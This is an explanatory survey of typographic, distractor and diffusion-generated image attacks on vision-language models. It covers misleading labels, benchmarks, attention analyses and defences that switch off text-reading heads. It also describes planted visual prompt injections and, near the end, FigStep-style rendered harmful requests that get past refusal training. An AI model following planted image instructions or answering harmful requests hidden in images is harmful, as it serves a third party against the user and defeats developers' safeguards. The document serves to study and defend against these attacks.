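# Typographic, diffusion-generated and distractor image attacks on vision-language models

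## How a vision-language model reads an image, spreads its attention and refuses

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read receipts and charts, and operate software or robots from screenshots and camera images. The content of an image can change what the model attends to, how it answers and which requests it refuses, sometimes in ways the user did not intend. Researchers have studied this mainly using words written in images, images made by diffusion models, and distractors.

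A typographic attack places readable words in an image to change what the model answers or does. The words may be a misleading label, such as the word "lamp" taped to a mug. They may be a rendered request, which the user submits as a picture of text instead of typing it. They may also be a visual prompt injection, which is text that a third party planted to redirect a model working for someone else. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, and an attacker can use one to make a picture for the attack. A distractor is image content that is irrelevant to the question or request, such as a holiday photo or a blank canvas.

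### From pixels to image tokens

Suppose a user gives a photograph of the labelled mug to Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The software resizes the picture to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 squares, called patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Treating a picture as a sequence of patches became common after *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that the transformer, the architecture behind language models, could recognise images this way. A part of the model called the vision encoder computes one vector for each patch. The model then averages neighbouring vectors until a 16-by-16 grid remains, and a linear map gives each of these 256 vectors the number of dimensions that the language model uses (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The resulting vectors, called image tokens, are the form in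 which the language model receives the image.

Each image token therefore represents an area of 56 by 56 pixels in the resized picture. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the fixed size can make text unreadable and small objects disappear, and describes an optional step that crops large pictures into pieces and encodes each piece separately. Other models divide images more finely. According to *VTCBench* (2025), the same 896-pixel square becomes 1,024 image tokens in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in its successor, Qwen3-VL. This matters for typographic attacks because they may fail on a low-resolution model only because it cannot read the text, not because it can resist the attack.

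*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL places the image vectors in its language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", next to the vectors for the typed words, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Special markers usually show where an image begins and ends, but nothing in this arrangement makes the model treat a sentence inside a photograph as scenery and a typed sentence as a request, so any such distinction has to come from training.

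Most of the models in the attack literature have a separate image encoder, often one descended from CLIP, but not every current model does. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that puts raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels through a single matrix multiplication and leaves the remaining processing to the language model.

### CLIP, and why it learned to read

CLIP is a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with a piece of text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training pulls the vector of a picture towards the vector of its own caption and away from other captions. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for vectors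 u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles; their lengths drop out. For a batch of N pairs, the training program computes all N × N similarities. The N true pairs should score high and the N² − N false ones low. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which gives more than a billion false pairs at every step. For picture i the loss is

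−log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(uᵢ, vₖ)/τ) ],

where τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns, and a matching term runs from captions to pictures. The encoder receives no list of objects to recognise. Anything in the pixels that helps to pick out the right caption lowers the loss.

Printed words in a picture help an encoder a great deal in matching it to its caption. The caption of a book cover photograph tends to contain the book's title, so an encoder that can read the title can find the match without recognizing anything else in the picture. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat the text in their pictures in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures. About 55% of the pictures contained text, and about 30% of all caption words also appeared in the picture, allowing for small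 misreadings by the text detector. When the researchers painted over the text, the average CLIP similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over randomly chosen areas instead lowered it only to 0.326.

That comparison is partly circular, because LAION's makers used CLIP itself to decide which pairs to keep. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained new models under identical settings on different subsets of three million pairs. The model trained only on pictures with text became the best at matching rendered words to their spelling, but reached just 5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. A model of the same design trained only on pictures without text reached 16%. So captions that repeat printed words are enough to teach a model to read, and can do so at the expense of recognizing objects. It is harder to say whether this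 fully explains how OpenAI's own CLIP learned to read, because OpenAI did not release its training set.

CLIP could read text in images, but unevenly. Radford and colleagues noticed this ability early in development and tested it by rendering sentences from film reviews as images. A simple classifier given only CLIP's vectors distinguished positive from negative sentences 80.5% of the time. On photographs of house numbers, CLIP was 51% accurate without extra training. The first misleading-label demonstration followed the same year.

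Later encoders kept this training method with some changes. SigLIP, which Gemma 3 uses, scores each picture-caption pair separately instead of comparing it with the whole batch, as *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. Developers now also deliberately train models to read text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists 30 million collected samples for text recognition and roughly as many synthetic ones in additional languages. Typographic attacks exploit this ability to read, but developers are unlikely to remove it because users want models that can read invoices and road signs.

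### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that its developers have added to training pictures. They take a picture x₀, draw random noise ε of the same size and mix the two as xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, where aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. A network receives the mixture, the step number and usually a caption, and training adjusts the network until its prediction of ε has a small squared error. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts, often over tens of steps. The caption influences every step, and several widely used generators turn it into vectors with CLIP's text encoder. An attacker can write a caption and use the resulting picture, or can add a term at each step that pushes the picture towards a chosen effect on another model,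 a method called guided diffusion.

### Attention shares and what they leave out

Inside the language model, tokens exchange information through attention. At each layer a token sends out a query vector q, and the model compares it with a key vector kⱼ for every token it may attend to. The comparison gives a score sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

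aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

In attention, each token receives a weighted sum of the other tokens' value vectors. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for the rest. An attention share is the fraction of a token's attention weight that goes to a given part of the input.

Suppose one relevant token has score 2 and n irrelevant tokens have score 0. Since e⁰ is 1, the relevant token's share of attention is e²/(e² + n). This share is 0.60 for n = 5 but 0.13 for n = 50, even though the token's score is the same. Its score would have to rise to about 4.3 to restore the 0.60 share. An image adds hundreds of tokens, so this dilution is at least a plausible way for distractors to do harm.

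The example shows only a tendency, because real scores are not all zero and a model has many attention heads that each compute their own weights. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found this tendency in Qwen2.5-VL when they asked it questions about one picture and added irrelevant pictures. The relevant picture received between 0.57 and 0.66 of the attention that the question's tokens gave to pictures when there was one distractor, and between 0.23 and 0.39 when there were five. An even split among six pictures would be 0.17.

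Such shares don't reliably measure influence on the answer. An attention weight only multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on an uninformative vector adds little. Information can also reach the answer indirectly. In the same model, the position that produces the answer never put more than 13% of its attention on image tokens at any layer, yet the model answered many visual questions correctly. The image's content had probably already moved to other tokens. Studies that *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) summarises find that it passes from image tokens to the question's tokens in the early and middle layers, and from there to the answer.

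An image token's share of attention gives some indication of how much it matters to the model's answer. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) reports that the older model LLaVA-1.5 performed about as well when the text was blocked from attending to the least-attended 90% of image tokens. Blocking the most-attended 10% lowered the score by more than half on TextVQA, a test that asks about words in photographs.

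In an attention knockout, researchers block chosen attention connections and record how the output changes. They add minus infinity to the scores for those connections before the softmax, so their weights become zero and the remaining weights grow to sum to one. Huynh and colleagues collected 2,323 questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly with the relevant picture alone but incorrectly when five distractors were added. Blocking attention from text tokens to the distractors in the middle layers corrected 47% of the answers, while blocking it only from the answering position corrected 3%. Researchers could not have distinguished these two routes from attention shares alone.

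Knockouts mislead mostly when they have no effect, because a model may normally use a connection and still be able to do without it. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran Qwen3-VL on pairs of pictures with different right answers and copied internal states from one run into the other to see which tokens the answer followed. When the model named objects in natural photographs, the answer followed the image tokens 97% of the time. Yet knocking out the direct connection from the image tokens to the final position did not reduce accuracy, because the model fell back on a second route through the question's tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes a related leak, in which tokens between the question and the answer pick up the blocked content and pass it on.

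### How refusal gets into the model

A pretrained language model continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, then commonly use reinforcement learning to reward the preferred behaviour. The Gemma 4 report lists the kinds of content its developers wanted to prevent, including hate speech, harassment and instructions for real-world harm. Most of the training examples are probably text, because collections of harmful typed requests are older and larger than collections with pictures, and developers usually build a vision-language model on top of a language model. This is an inference, since developers seldom publish the proportions. If it is right, a harmful request that arrives as image tokens resembles the training examples less than the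 same request in typed words does.

Training of this kind gives a model a refusal threshold, which is how readily it refuses overall, separate from how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The threshold varies widely between models. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models, some of them both with and without a reasoning mode, on 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding requests sent as text only. The rate of over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, ranged from 3.5% in the least strict configuration to 87.4% in the strictest.

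### What counts as a successful attack

The word "attack" covers very different outcomes. A model that calls a mug labelled "lamp" a lamp has given a wrong answer, which leaves the user worse off but breaks no rule about harmful content. A tester needs only the correct answer to score it.

Answering a harmful request is a different failure. The user is the attacker and wants something that the developer trained the model to refuse. The model may understand the picture perfectly, and a request rendered as text in the image works only if the model can read it. To score the attack, someone has to decide whether the reply helps with the harmful purpose or merely changes the subject or describes the picture.

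When a model obeys an instruction that a third party planted in an image, the user is the victim. The text might tell a shopping assistant to recommend a certain brand. Recommending a brand is not harmful in itself, so refusal training does little to stop the model from following the wrong person's instruction. A model can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. Improving its ability to read text, for example, should reduce wrong answers about documents but also expose it to more planted instructions.

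For harmful requests and planted instructions, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge finds that the model did what the attacker wanted. The judge is a model or person that labels each answer as a refusal, a harmless answer or harmful compliance. The reported rate depends on the judge, and a larger test does not reduce a judge's errors if they lean in one direction. Zhang and colleagues had a second model relabel 85,927 answers simply as refused or answered, and the two judges agreed on 95.3%. Judging whether an answer is harmful enough to count is harder, so agreement is likely to be lower there.

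An attack's reported success rate also depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per set of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore works at least once in twenty tries 64% of the time, so two studies can report 5% and 64% for the same weakness.

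Measured rates are also uncertain because of chance. For a rate p measured on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side. Huynh and colleagues measured a repair rate of 47% on 2,323 questions. Its standard error is 1.0 percentage point, which matches the interval of 45% to 49% that they computed by resampling. With 100 items and a rate of 50%, the interval runs from about 40% to 60%, so a ten-point difference between two models tested on separate sets of that size could easily be due to chance. The formula understates the uncertainty when test items are near-copies of each other, because they are not independent.

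### What the attacker can reach

Someone with full access to a model has its weights, so they can calculate how to change each pixel to make a chosen answer more likely. A researcher with the same access can run knockouts. Someone with query access can only send inputs and read the answers. Zhang and colleagues studied an especially weak form of query access, in which the user controls only the text and whether a picture goes with it, and sends each request once.

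An attack transfers when an input made using one model succeeds against another. The attacker prepares a picture on a surrogate model, an open one whose weights are available, and then tries it on a closed one. An attacker can therefore use a method that needs weights against a frontier system, one of the most capable models of its time, which outsiders can usually use only through its developer's service. Many typographic attacks and all ordinary distractors need no such preparation, because anybody can print a word or attach a photo. Lack of access limits explanations of attacks more than the attacks themselves. Knockouts require weights, so outside researchers' internal evidence comes from open models, often with fewer than ten billion parameters. Whether that evidence applies to frontier systems is a guess until someone with access checks.

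## Benchmarks and internal studies of misleading words in images

OpenAI's researchers came across misleading labels in early 2021 while studying what individual neurons in CLIP respond to. A neuron here is one of the numbers a layer computes, and it responds to a picture when that number is high. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the pictures that gave each neuron its highest values. One neuron responded to spiders, Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and OpenAI reported that the researchers could use this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

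To use CLIP as a classifier, a tester writes one caption for each class and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's vector. When Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP assigned 95.5% probability to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat". Handwritten notes often worked as well, so the attack needed "no more technology than pen and paper". But the classes are single objects, with no entry for a meerkat with writing across it, so the test can't show whether the model no longer recognizes the animal or just has no way to report both the animal and the word.

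Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested whether CLIP's image vector keeps written words separate from visual content. They found a "deeply rooted correlation" between written words and the things they name. Even so, a linear projection could separate much of the written content from the visual content, according to *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025). A linear projection multiplies every vector by the same matrix, which keeps some directions and removes others. It could separate spelling from appearance only because the two do not occupy exactly the same directions. This result encouraged later attempts to find the parts of the encoder that carry written words and switch them off.

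### Photographs with the wrong word beside the object

Most benchmarks use software to add the words to images. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a large dataset of this kind for full vision-language models instead of CLIP classifiers. They varied the task and the look of the text, including its size, colour, opacity and position. Leading models of the time were vulnerable, and the text's size, colour and opacity affected how often the attack worked.

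For *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026), nine people photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The set has 1,162 photographs, with 660 different objects and 206 different words. The researchers also made two altered copies of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the note's own colour and one with the same word in a digital font. The object and the note are the same in all three versions, so a difference in accuracy comes from the writing.

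Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-style models on choosing between two captions, one naming the object and one naming the written word. Handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and words in the digital font lowered it by 36. They also gave twelve vision-language models the same choice as a two-option question. The table gives some of the results, as the percentage of photographs for which the model chose the object.

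| Model | Note blank | Handwritten word | Digital font |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (the version inside LLaVA) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| SigLIP, base size | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
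| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. OpenAI's encoder scored 34%, so it chose the handwritten word about twice as often as the object. The two-option format probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary use, because it offers the written word as an answer and excludes all other wrong answers.

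Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten encoders of the same design, trained by one group on different collections of captioned pictures. The encoders' accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68% to 92%. It was 89% with an unfiltered collection, but 71% when the collection kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had scored as well matched. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that painting over the text in LAION pictures lowered their CLIP scores. A CLIP-based filter will tend to keep pictures that contain their own captions, and an encoder trained on those learns to rely on written text. Some of the higher accuracies may only reflect poor reading, though, because SCAM does not distinguish encoders that resist the text from those that read it badly.

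The same doubt applies to patch size. With the design and data held fixed, an encoder with 32-pixel patches scored 75% and one with 16-pixel patches scored 69%, perhaps because handwriting is harder to make out in coarse patches. When trained on the same data, SigLIP scored 76% and CLIP 69%. Encoder size had no clear relation to robustness, but larger notes lowered scores more.

The size of the language model mattered more. Every LLaVA version in the table uses the OpenAI encoder that scored 34% as a classifier, yet the 34B version reached 85%, so the image tokens must still contain enough information for a good language model to identify the object. The comparison somewhat understates the encoder's ability, because the classifier uses a single summary vector while LLaVA receives the vectors of the separate patches. Larger models did not always score higher. Gemma 3 scored six points lower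 at 12B than at 4B, a gap unlikely to be due to chance with 1,162 photographs, and Llama 3.2 Vision scored 71% at 90B, below the much smaller LLaVA 34B. Larger models also tend to be trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Westerhoff and colleagues also replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better on SCAM, keeping the language model and the training the same. They saw no clear gain in robustness, and the model got worse overall. They call the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that the encoder rankings may not be a good guide to choosing an encoder for a larger model.

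Words added by software are, on average, a good substitute for real ones, but the two don't always fool a model on the same pictures. Handwriting fooled the vision-language models on an average of 325 photographs, and the digital version of the same word fooled them on only 201 of those. Researchers can therefore use synthetic labels to compare models, but with less confidence about any particular scene. Physical labels on roads and in front of robots raise further problems of distance and viewing angle.

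These benchmarks test attacks on one image at a time. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) studied attacks on sets of images that never use the same word twice. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an extension of the earlier work. Repetition would make an attack easy to spot, since a filter could look for repeated words. Without repetition, the attacker can't put the most effective word on every image and has to decide which word to put on each one. An average over randomly assigned words would therefore understate what a careful attacker could do.

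### Questions that require reading, and questions that don't

A model could score perfectly on SCAM by ignoring all text. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, built RIO-Bench to rule out that strategy. They started from TextVQA's photographs and reading questions because the photographs also have object labels. For each photograph, they wrote a second question about an object, then added misleading text for each question. Each scene therefore has four tests: an object question and a text question, each with and without the added text.

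For the multiple-choice object questions, the added word is one of the three wrong options. For the text questions, a language model wrote a short phrase that contradicts the right answer, and software placed it away from the words needed to answer the question. The added text never covers the original text, so a person should be able to answer all four.

Six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters answered 92% to 97% of the object questions correctly on clean pictures, and 51% to 74% on pictures with a misleading word. Accuracy on the text questions fell less, by 4 to 9 points. Words close in meaning to the object lowered accuracy the most. Qwen2.5-VL scored 72% when the word named a distant category and 58% when it named something closely related to the object, with the same four options. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on superficial associations between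 words and objects. The difference may also have a simpler cause. Related things tend to look alike, so the picture gives less evidence against the wrong word.

### Two texts in the same place

A model may also have to choose which text in an image to read. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 images in which two phrases occupy the same space, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people, with no limit on time or viewing distance, read the outlined phrase correctly in 99.7% of cases and the shaded one in 96.3%.

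Six recent closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read the outlines nearly as well, with scores mostly above 93%, but none got more than 1% of the shaded phrases exactly right. Telling the models that there was a second phrase and how to look for it mainly led them to make one up. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from reporting about one phrase per image to two, but the second phrase the models gave usually had nothing to do with the picture.

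Shrinking the images from 512 to 64 pixels on a side reversed the result. The outlines disappeared for people and models alike, and the models read between 94% and 100% of the shaded phrases. The shading in the full-size images was therefore clear enough to read, at least after resizing. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that models prioritize fine detail when an image contains both fine detail and coarse shading. But they did not show the models the shaded letters alone at full size, so the models may just have trouble reading large, soft letters. All the images also use one font. Even with those limits, the result matters when people check images for planted text, because a reviewer looking at a thumbnail may read a different sentence from a model working from the full-size file.

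### Letter shapes or meanings

When the word "iPod" in a picture moves the picture's vector towards the caption "iPod", the encoder may be representing the word's meaning or only matching its spelling. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) distinguishes these possibilities using synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch", and words that look alike but differ in meaning, such as "house" and "horse". An encoder that represents meaning should give similar vectors to pictures of synonyms, while one that represents only letter shapes should give similar vectors to pictures of look-alikes.

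Wang and Ma followed the words through the encoder layer by layer and measured the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at each point. This is roughly the number of independent directions that a set of vectors needs. One common way to estimate it is to find the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and to take the smallest k for which

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ 0.95,

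where d is the length of the vectors. A falling value means that the layer is compressing what it received.

Spelling and meaning competed in the early layers. In later layers, the dimension fell and the encoder separated words by meaning better, but mostly because it got better at telling spellings apart. Clear differences in meaning appeared only in the last block of layers. A misleading label may therefore fool a CLIP classifier even if the encoder understands very little of what it means, since the label and the wrong caption usually contain the same word.

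Vision encoders can learn some of the meaning of written words even when trained without captions. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours of each rendered word in a vision model with its ten nearest in text models. Two large versions of DINOv3, trained only on pictures, shared 12% to 14% of these neighbours with the text models. Vision models with no detectable sensitivity to meaning shared at most 5%, which similar spelling may largely explain. The effect is weak, since even with four rendered pictures per word, one of the two DINOv3 models placed a synonym among the ten nearest words only about 2% of the time. Further training guided by text, on pictures in which a detector found no writing, raised that to 11%.

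*Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that models gradually learn to understand what images show from the start of training, but become able to read text in them abruptly, after a long period of training.

### Switching off the heads that carry words

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, studied five encoders from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, to find the parts that turn a written word into a wrong classification. These encoders have a vector for each image patch and another called the class token, which gathers information from the patches through attention. A CLIP classifier compares only the class token's final vector with the captions, so a misleading word can change the classification only if it affects that vector.

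Hufe and colleagues first looked for the layers where information about the written word reaches the class token. They wrote wrong class names on pictures from ImageNet-100, a set with 100 kinds of object. At every layer they trained two linear probes, which are simple classifiers that see only the class token's vector. One was trained to name the object and the other to name the written word. The object probe improved gradually through the layers. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved steeply in the second half and ended above 99% accuracy in every encoder. Attention layers added most of the information about the word, so they concentrated on attention heads.

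Next they gave each head a score. They placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs, in the lowest two rows of patches, and measured how much of the class token's attention went there:

T = Σₓ [ Σ_{j in text} aⱼ(x) / Σ_{all patches j} aⱼ(x) ],

where x runs over the photographs and aⱼ(x) is the attention weight on patch j. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, even attention would put about 14% on the text. Most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the encoder. The word probe began its steep rise only after the layers that contained these heads.

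The third step tested the heads by removing them, since a high attention share does not prove that a head matters. In order from the highest score, the procedure set each head's contribution to the class token to zero. It kept the head off if this raised accuracy on the pictures with misleading words, and skipped it otherwise. It stopped before accuracy on clean pictures fell by one percentage point, or after too many skips in a row. It switched off between 8 and 29 heads per encoder, at most a tenth of the total.

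The researchers also adjusted the heads gradually instead of removing them. They set the class token's attention weight on itself to α and rescaled its weights on the patches to sum to 1 − α. Raising α reduced the information passing from the patches to the class token through these heads, and the misleading word lost its effect, while lowering α gave the word more influence. This is stronger evidence of cause than the scores, because the picture stayed the same and only the chosen heads changed.

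One attention head in the smallest encoder also responded to text that was already in the images. It put more attention on the patches when a picture contained writing. It separated out a group of ordinary ImageNet pictures that, on inspection, had watermarks and copyright marks.

### What the switch restores and what it costs

Switching the heads off raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with misleading words by 17 to 22 points. The second-smallest encoder went from 51.9% to 72.2%, compared with 79.8% on clean pictures. Across the five encoders, switching the heads off recovered between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to the words, so the words must also act through other parts of the encoders. On three sets of real photographs with handwritten notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures mostly changed by less than one point, though one encoder lost 1.7 points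 on a test of aircraft types.

Reading accuracy fell much more. Hufe and colleagues tested the encoders on IIIT5K, a set of cropped photographs of words, where the encoder picks the right word from a list. With the shorter lists, accuracy fell from about 66% to 36% for the second-smallest encoder and from about 75% to 54% for the largest. Across all the encoders and both list lengths, it fell by roughly 8 to 30 points. The heads that let a wrong label through are evidently also heads that the encoder uses to read, so Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered encoders only where the danger from planted text outweighs the value of reading.

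A much simpler method than switching off attention heads is to find text in the picture with a separate detector and blur it. When the two were compared, blurring did better on every encoder under attack. On the second-largest, it reached 79.6%, against 68.8% with the heads off, and it barely affected results on clean pictures. Blurring has to run on every picture, whereas the heads need switching off only once, but the comparison still favours blurring for anyone who just wants a classifier that ignores text. The work on heads is more valuable for showing how the word influences the classifier.

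### Finding the heads with random directions

Hufe and colleagues needed labelled pictures and many rounds of testing to choose their attention heads, while Liu and colleagues wanted to find such heads from a small set of unlabelled pictures. They added random words near the edges of 1,280 pictures, recorded where the words were, and then examined the heads in the last fifth of the encoder's layers.

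Their method also takes account of what a head passes on, which attention weights leave out. They choose a direction u at random in the space of the head's output. For each patch j, the value Vⱼ = vⱼ · u gives the amount of that direction in the patch's value vector. The head's output along u is the weighted sum F = Σⱼ aⱼVⱼ. Differentiating through the softmax shows how F changes when the attention score sⱼ of one patch goes up a little:

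∂F/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(Vⱼ − F).

A patch scores high on this measure if it receives attention and contains more of the direction than the head's output does on average. Suppose a patch has an attention weight of 0.3 and a value of 2, and the head's average, F, is 0.8. The patch's score is 0.3 × (2 − 0.8) = 0.36. A patch with a value of 0.8 would score zero, however much attention it receives.

Liu and colleagues average the positive scores separately over the patches with text and the patches without text, then divide the first average by the sum of the two. A result near 1 means that the head mainly passes on content from the text for this direction. They repeat this for 16 random directions per dimension, average the results and switch off the heads that stand out from the others in their layer.

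The argument for using random directions is that a head's output has few dimensions, so some random directions will lie close to the one that carries written words. If each draw has a 1% chance of success, 299 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success. This supports only the claim that the draws will include a good direction, whereas the method averages over all of them, good and bad. The case for averaging is therefore mostly empirical. Repeating the procedure with different random draws gave almost the same results in most tests.

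In one CLIP encoder, the method raised accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading labels, from 53% to 76%, and reduced the share of answers that followed the written word from 42% to 14%. It switched off 15 heads in that encoder, but a stricter threshold that selected only four still raised accuracy to 67%. Averaged over five encoders, the method beat Dyslexify by 2.5 to 8 points on all three sets of labelled photographs, at the same accuracy on clean pictures, though Dyslexify did better on some individual encoders. Liu and colleagues found that the method lowered accuracy on ordinary object recognition by about half a point on average. They report no test of the encoders' ability to read text.

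### Whether this carries over to models that answer in text

Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to the vision encoders of seven current open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, and tested them on RIO-Bench's object questions. Accuracy improved in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and difficulty, but only slightly. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 70.1% to 71.7%, Gemma 3 4B went from 44.4% to 46.1%, and InternVL3.5-14B did not change. These gains are much smaller than the gains of up to 36 points on CLIP classifiers, and most of the accuracy loss remained, though Liu and colleagues call the gains substantial.

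Part of the explanation is probably technical. Many of these models have no class token, so the researchers used the first image token instead when they looked for heads. The language model also receives all the patch vectors, so turning off a few late heads doesn't remove information about a word that reached those vectors in earlier layers. Hufe and colleagues had warned that this might limit their method in models such as LLaVA.

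The language model may also contribute to the problem. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten vision-language models pictures with text that sometimes contradicted them, and the models relied disproportionately on the text. If a language model favours text over pictures in general, fixing the encoder will not remove that bias.

The training experiments that Waseda and colleagues ran point the same way. They fine-tuned models on RIO-Bench's training pictures, meaning that they continued the training of a finished model on new examples. One version saw only object questions with misleading words, which teaches it to ignore text. The other saw a mixture of object and text questions. They also tried a prompt from Cheng and colleagues that asks the model to reason about the picture before it answers. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent correct:

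| Version | Object question, clean | Object question, misleading word | Text question, clean | Text question, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Prompted to reason first | 96.2 | 64.0 | 72.1 | 70.3 |
| Trained to ignore text | 97.9 | 98.7 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained on both kinds | 98.1 | 98.7 | 84.1 | 85.1 |

Training only on object questions made the model robust, but it lost much of its reading ability, the same trade-off seen with Dyslexify. Training on the mixture avoided this. The researchers then applied the mixed training to one part of Qwen2.5-VL at a time. Training only the vision encoder left accuracy on attacked object questions at 62%, slightly below the 66% measured before training. Training only the language model raised it to 98.5%, with almost no loss in reading ability. The language model can use the question to determine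 whether the text is relevant, while an ordinary encoder processes the image without access to the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that receives an instruction, and instructing it to ignore text made it more robust to misleading labels.

The near-perfect scores after training may overstate how well the model resists misleading words. The trained Qwen3-VL did better on attacked object questions than on clean ones, and best when the added word was closest in meaning to the right answer. The added word in this benchmark is always a wrong option, so a model that has learned to recognise the overlaid lettering can rule out that option, making the question easier than the clean version. Tests with handwritten notes, or with labels that are sometimes correct, would show how much of the improvement depends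 on this shortcut.

Reasoning in text does not clearly help either. The reasoning prompt raised Llama 3.2 Vision's score on attacked object questions from 59% to 74% and also improved its reading, but it made Qwen3-VL worse at both. The prompt was written for object questions, which may explain some of Qwen3-VL's decline in reading but not its lower score on objects. Prompting an ordinary model to reason is also a poor test of how a model trained to reason at length would behave. Such a model could identify a word as writing on a note rather than a description of the object, or it could read the word early and base the rest of its reasoning on it.

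## Experiments that move a harmful request from text into an image

The text in an image can be the harmful request itself instead of a misleading label. Researchers have tested whether models refuse such a request as readily as the same request in typed text. In the first experiments, in 2023, models refused the image version less readily. In a detailed comparison from April 2026, however, putting the request in an image made attacks much less successful on two of four models. The studies differ mainly in the typed requests they used for comparison and in how well the models could read the images.

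### The first rendered requests

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) put harmful requests into images and sent them to six open vision-language models, pairing each image with a neutral typed instruction. The 500 questions covered ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. Human reviewers counted a question as a success if any of five tries produced a prohibited answer. By that count, the images succeeded on 82.5% of the questions and the plain typed questions on 44.8%. Counting five tries inflates both numbers, but not enough to explain the difference. With a single try on a smaller set, the images succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and up to 60% on two other models.

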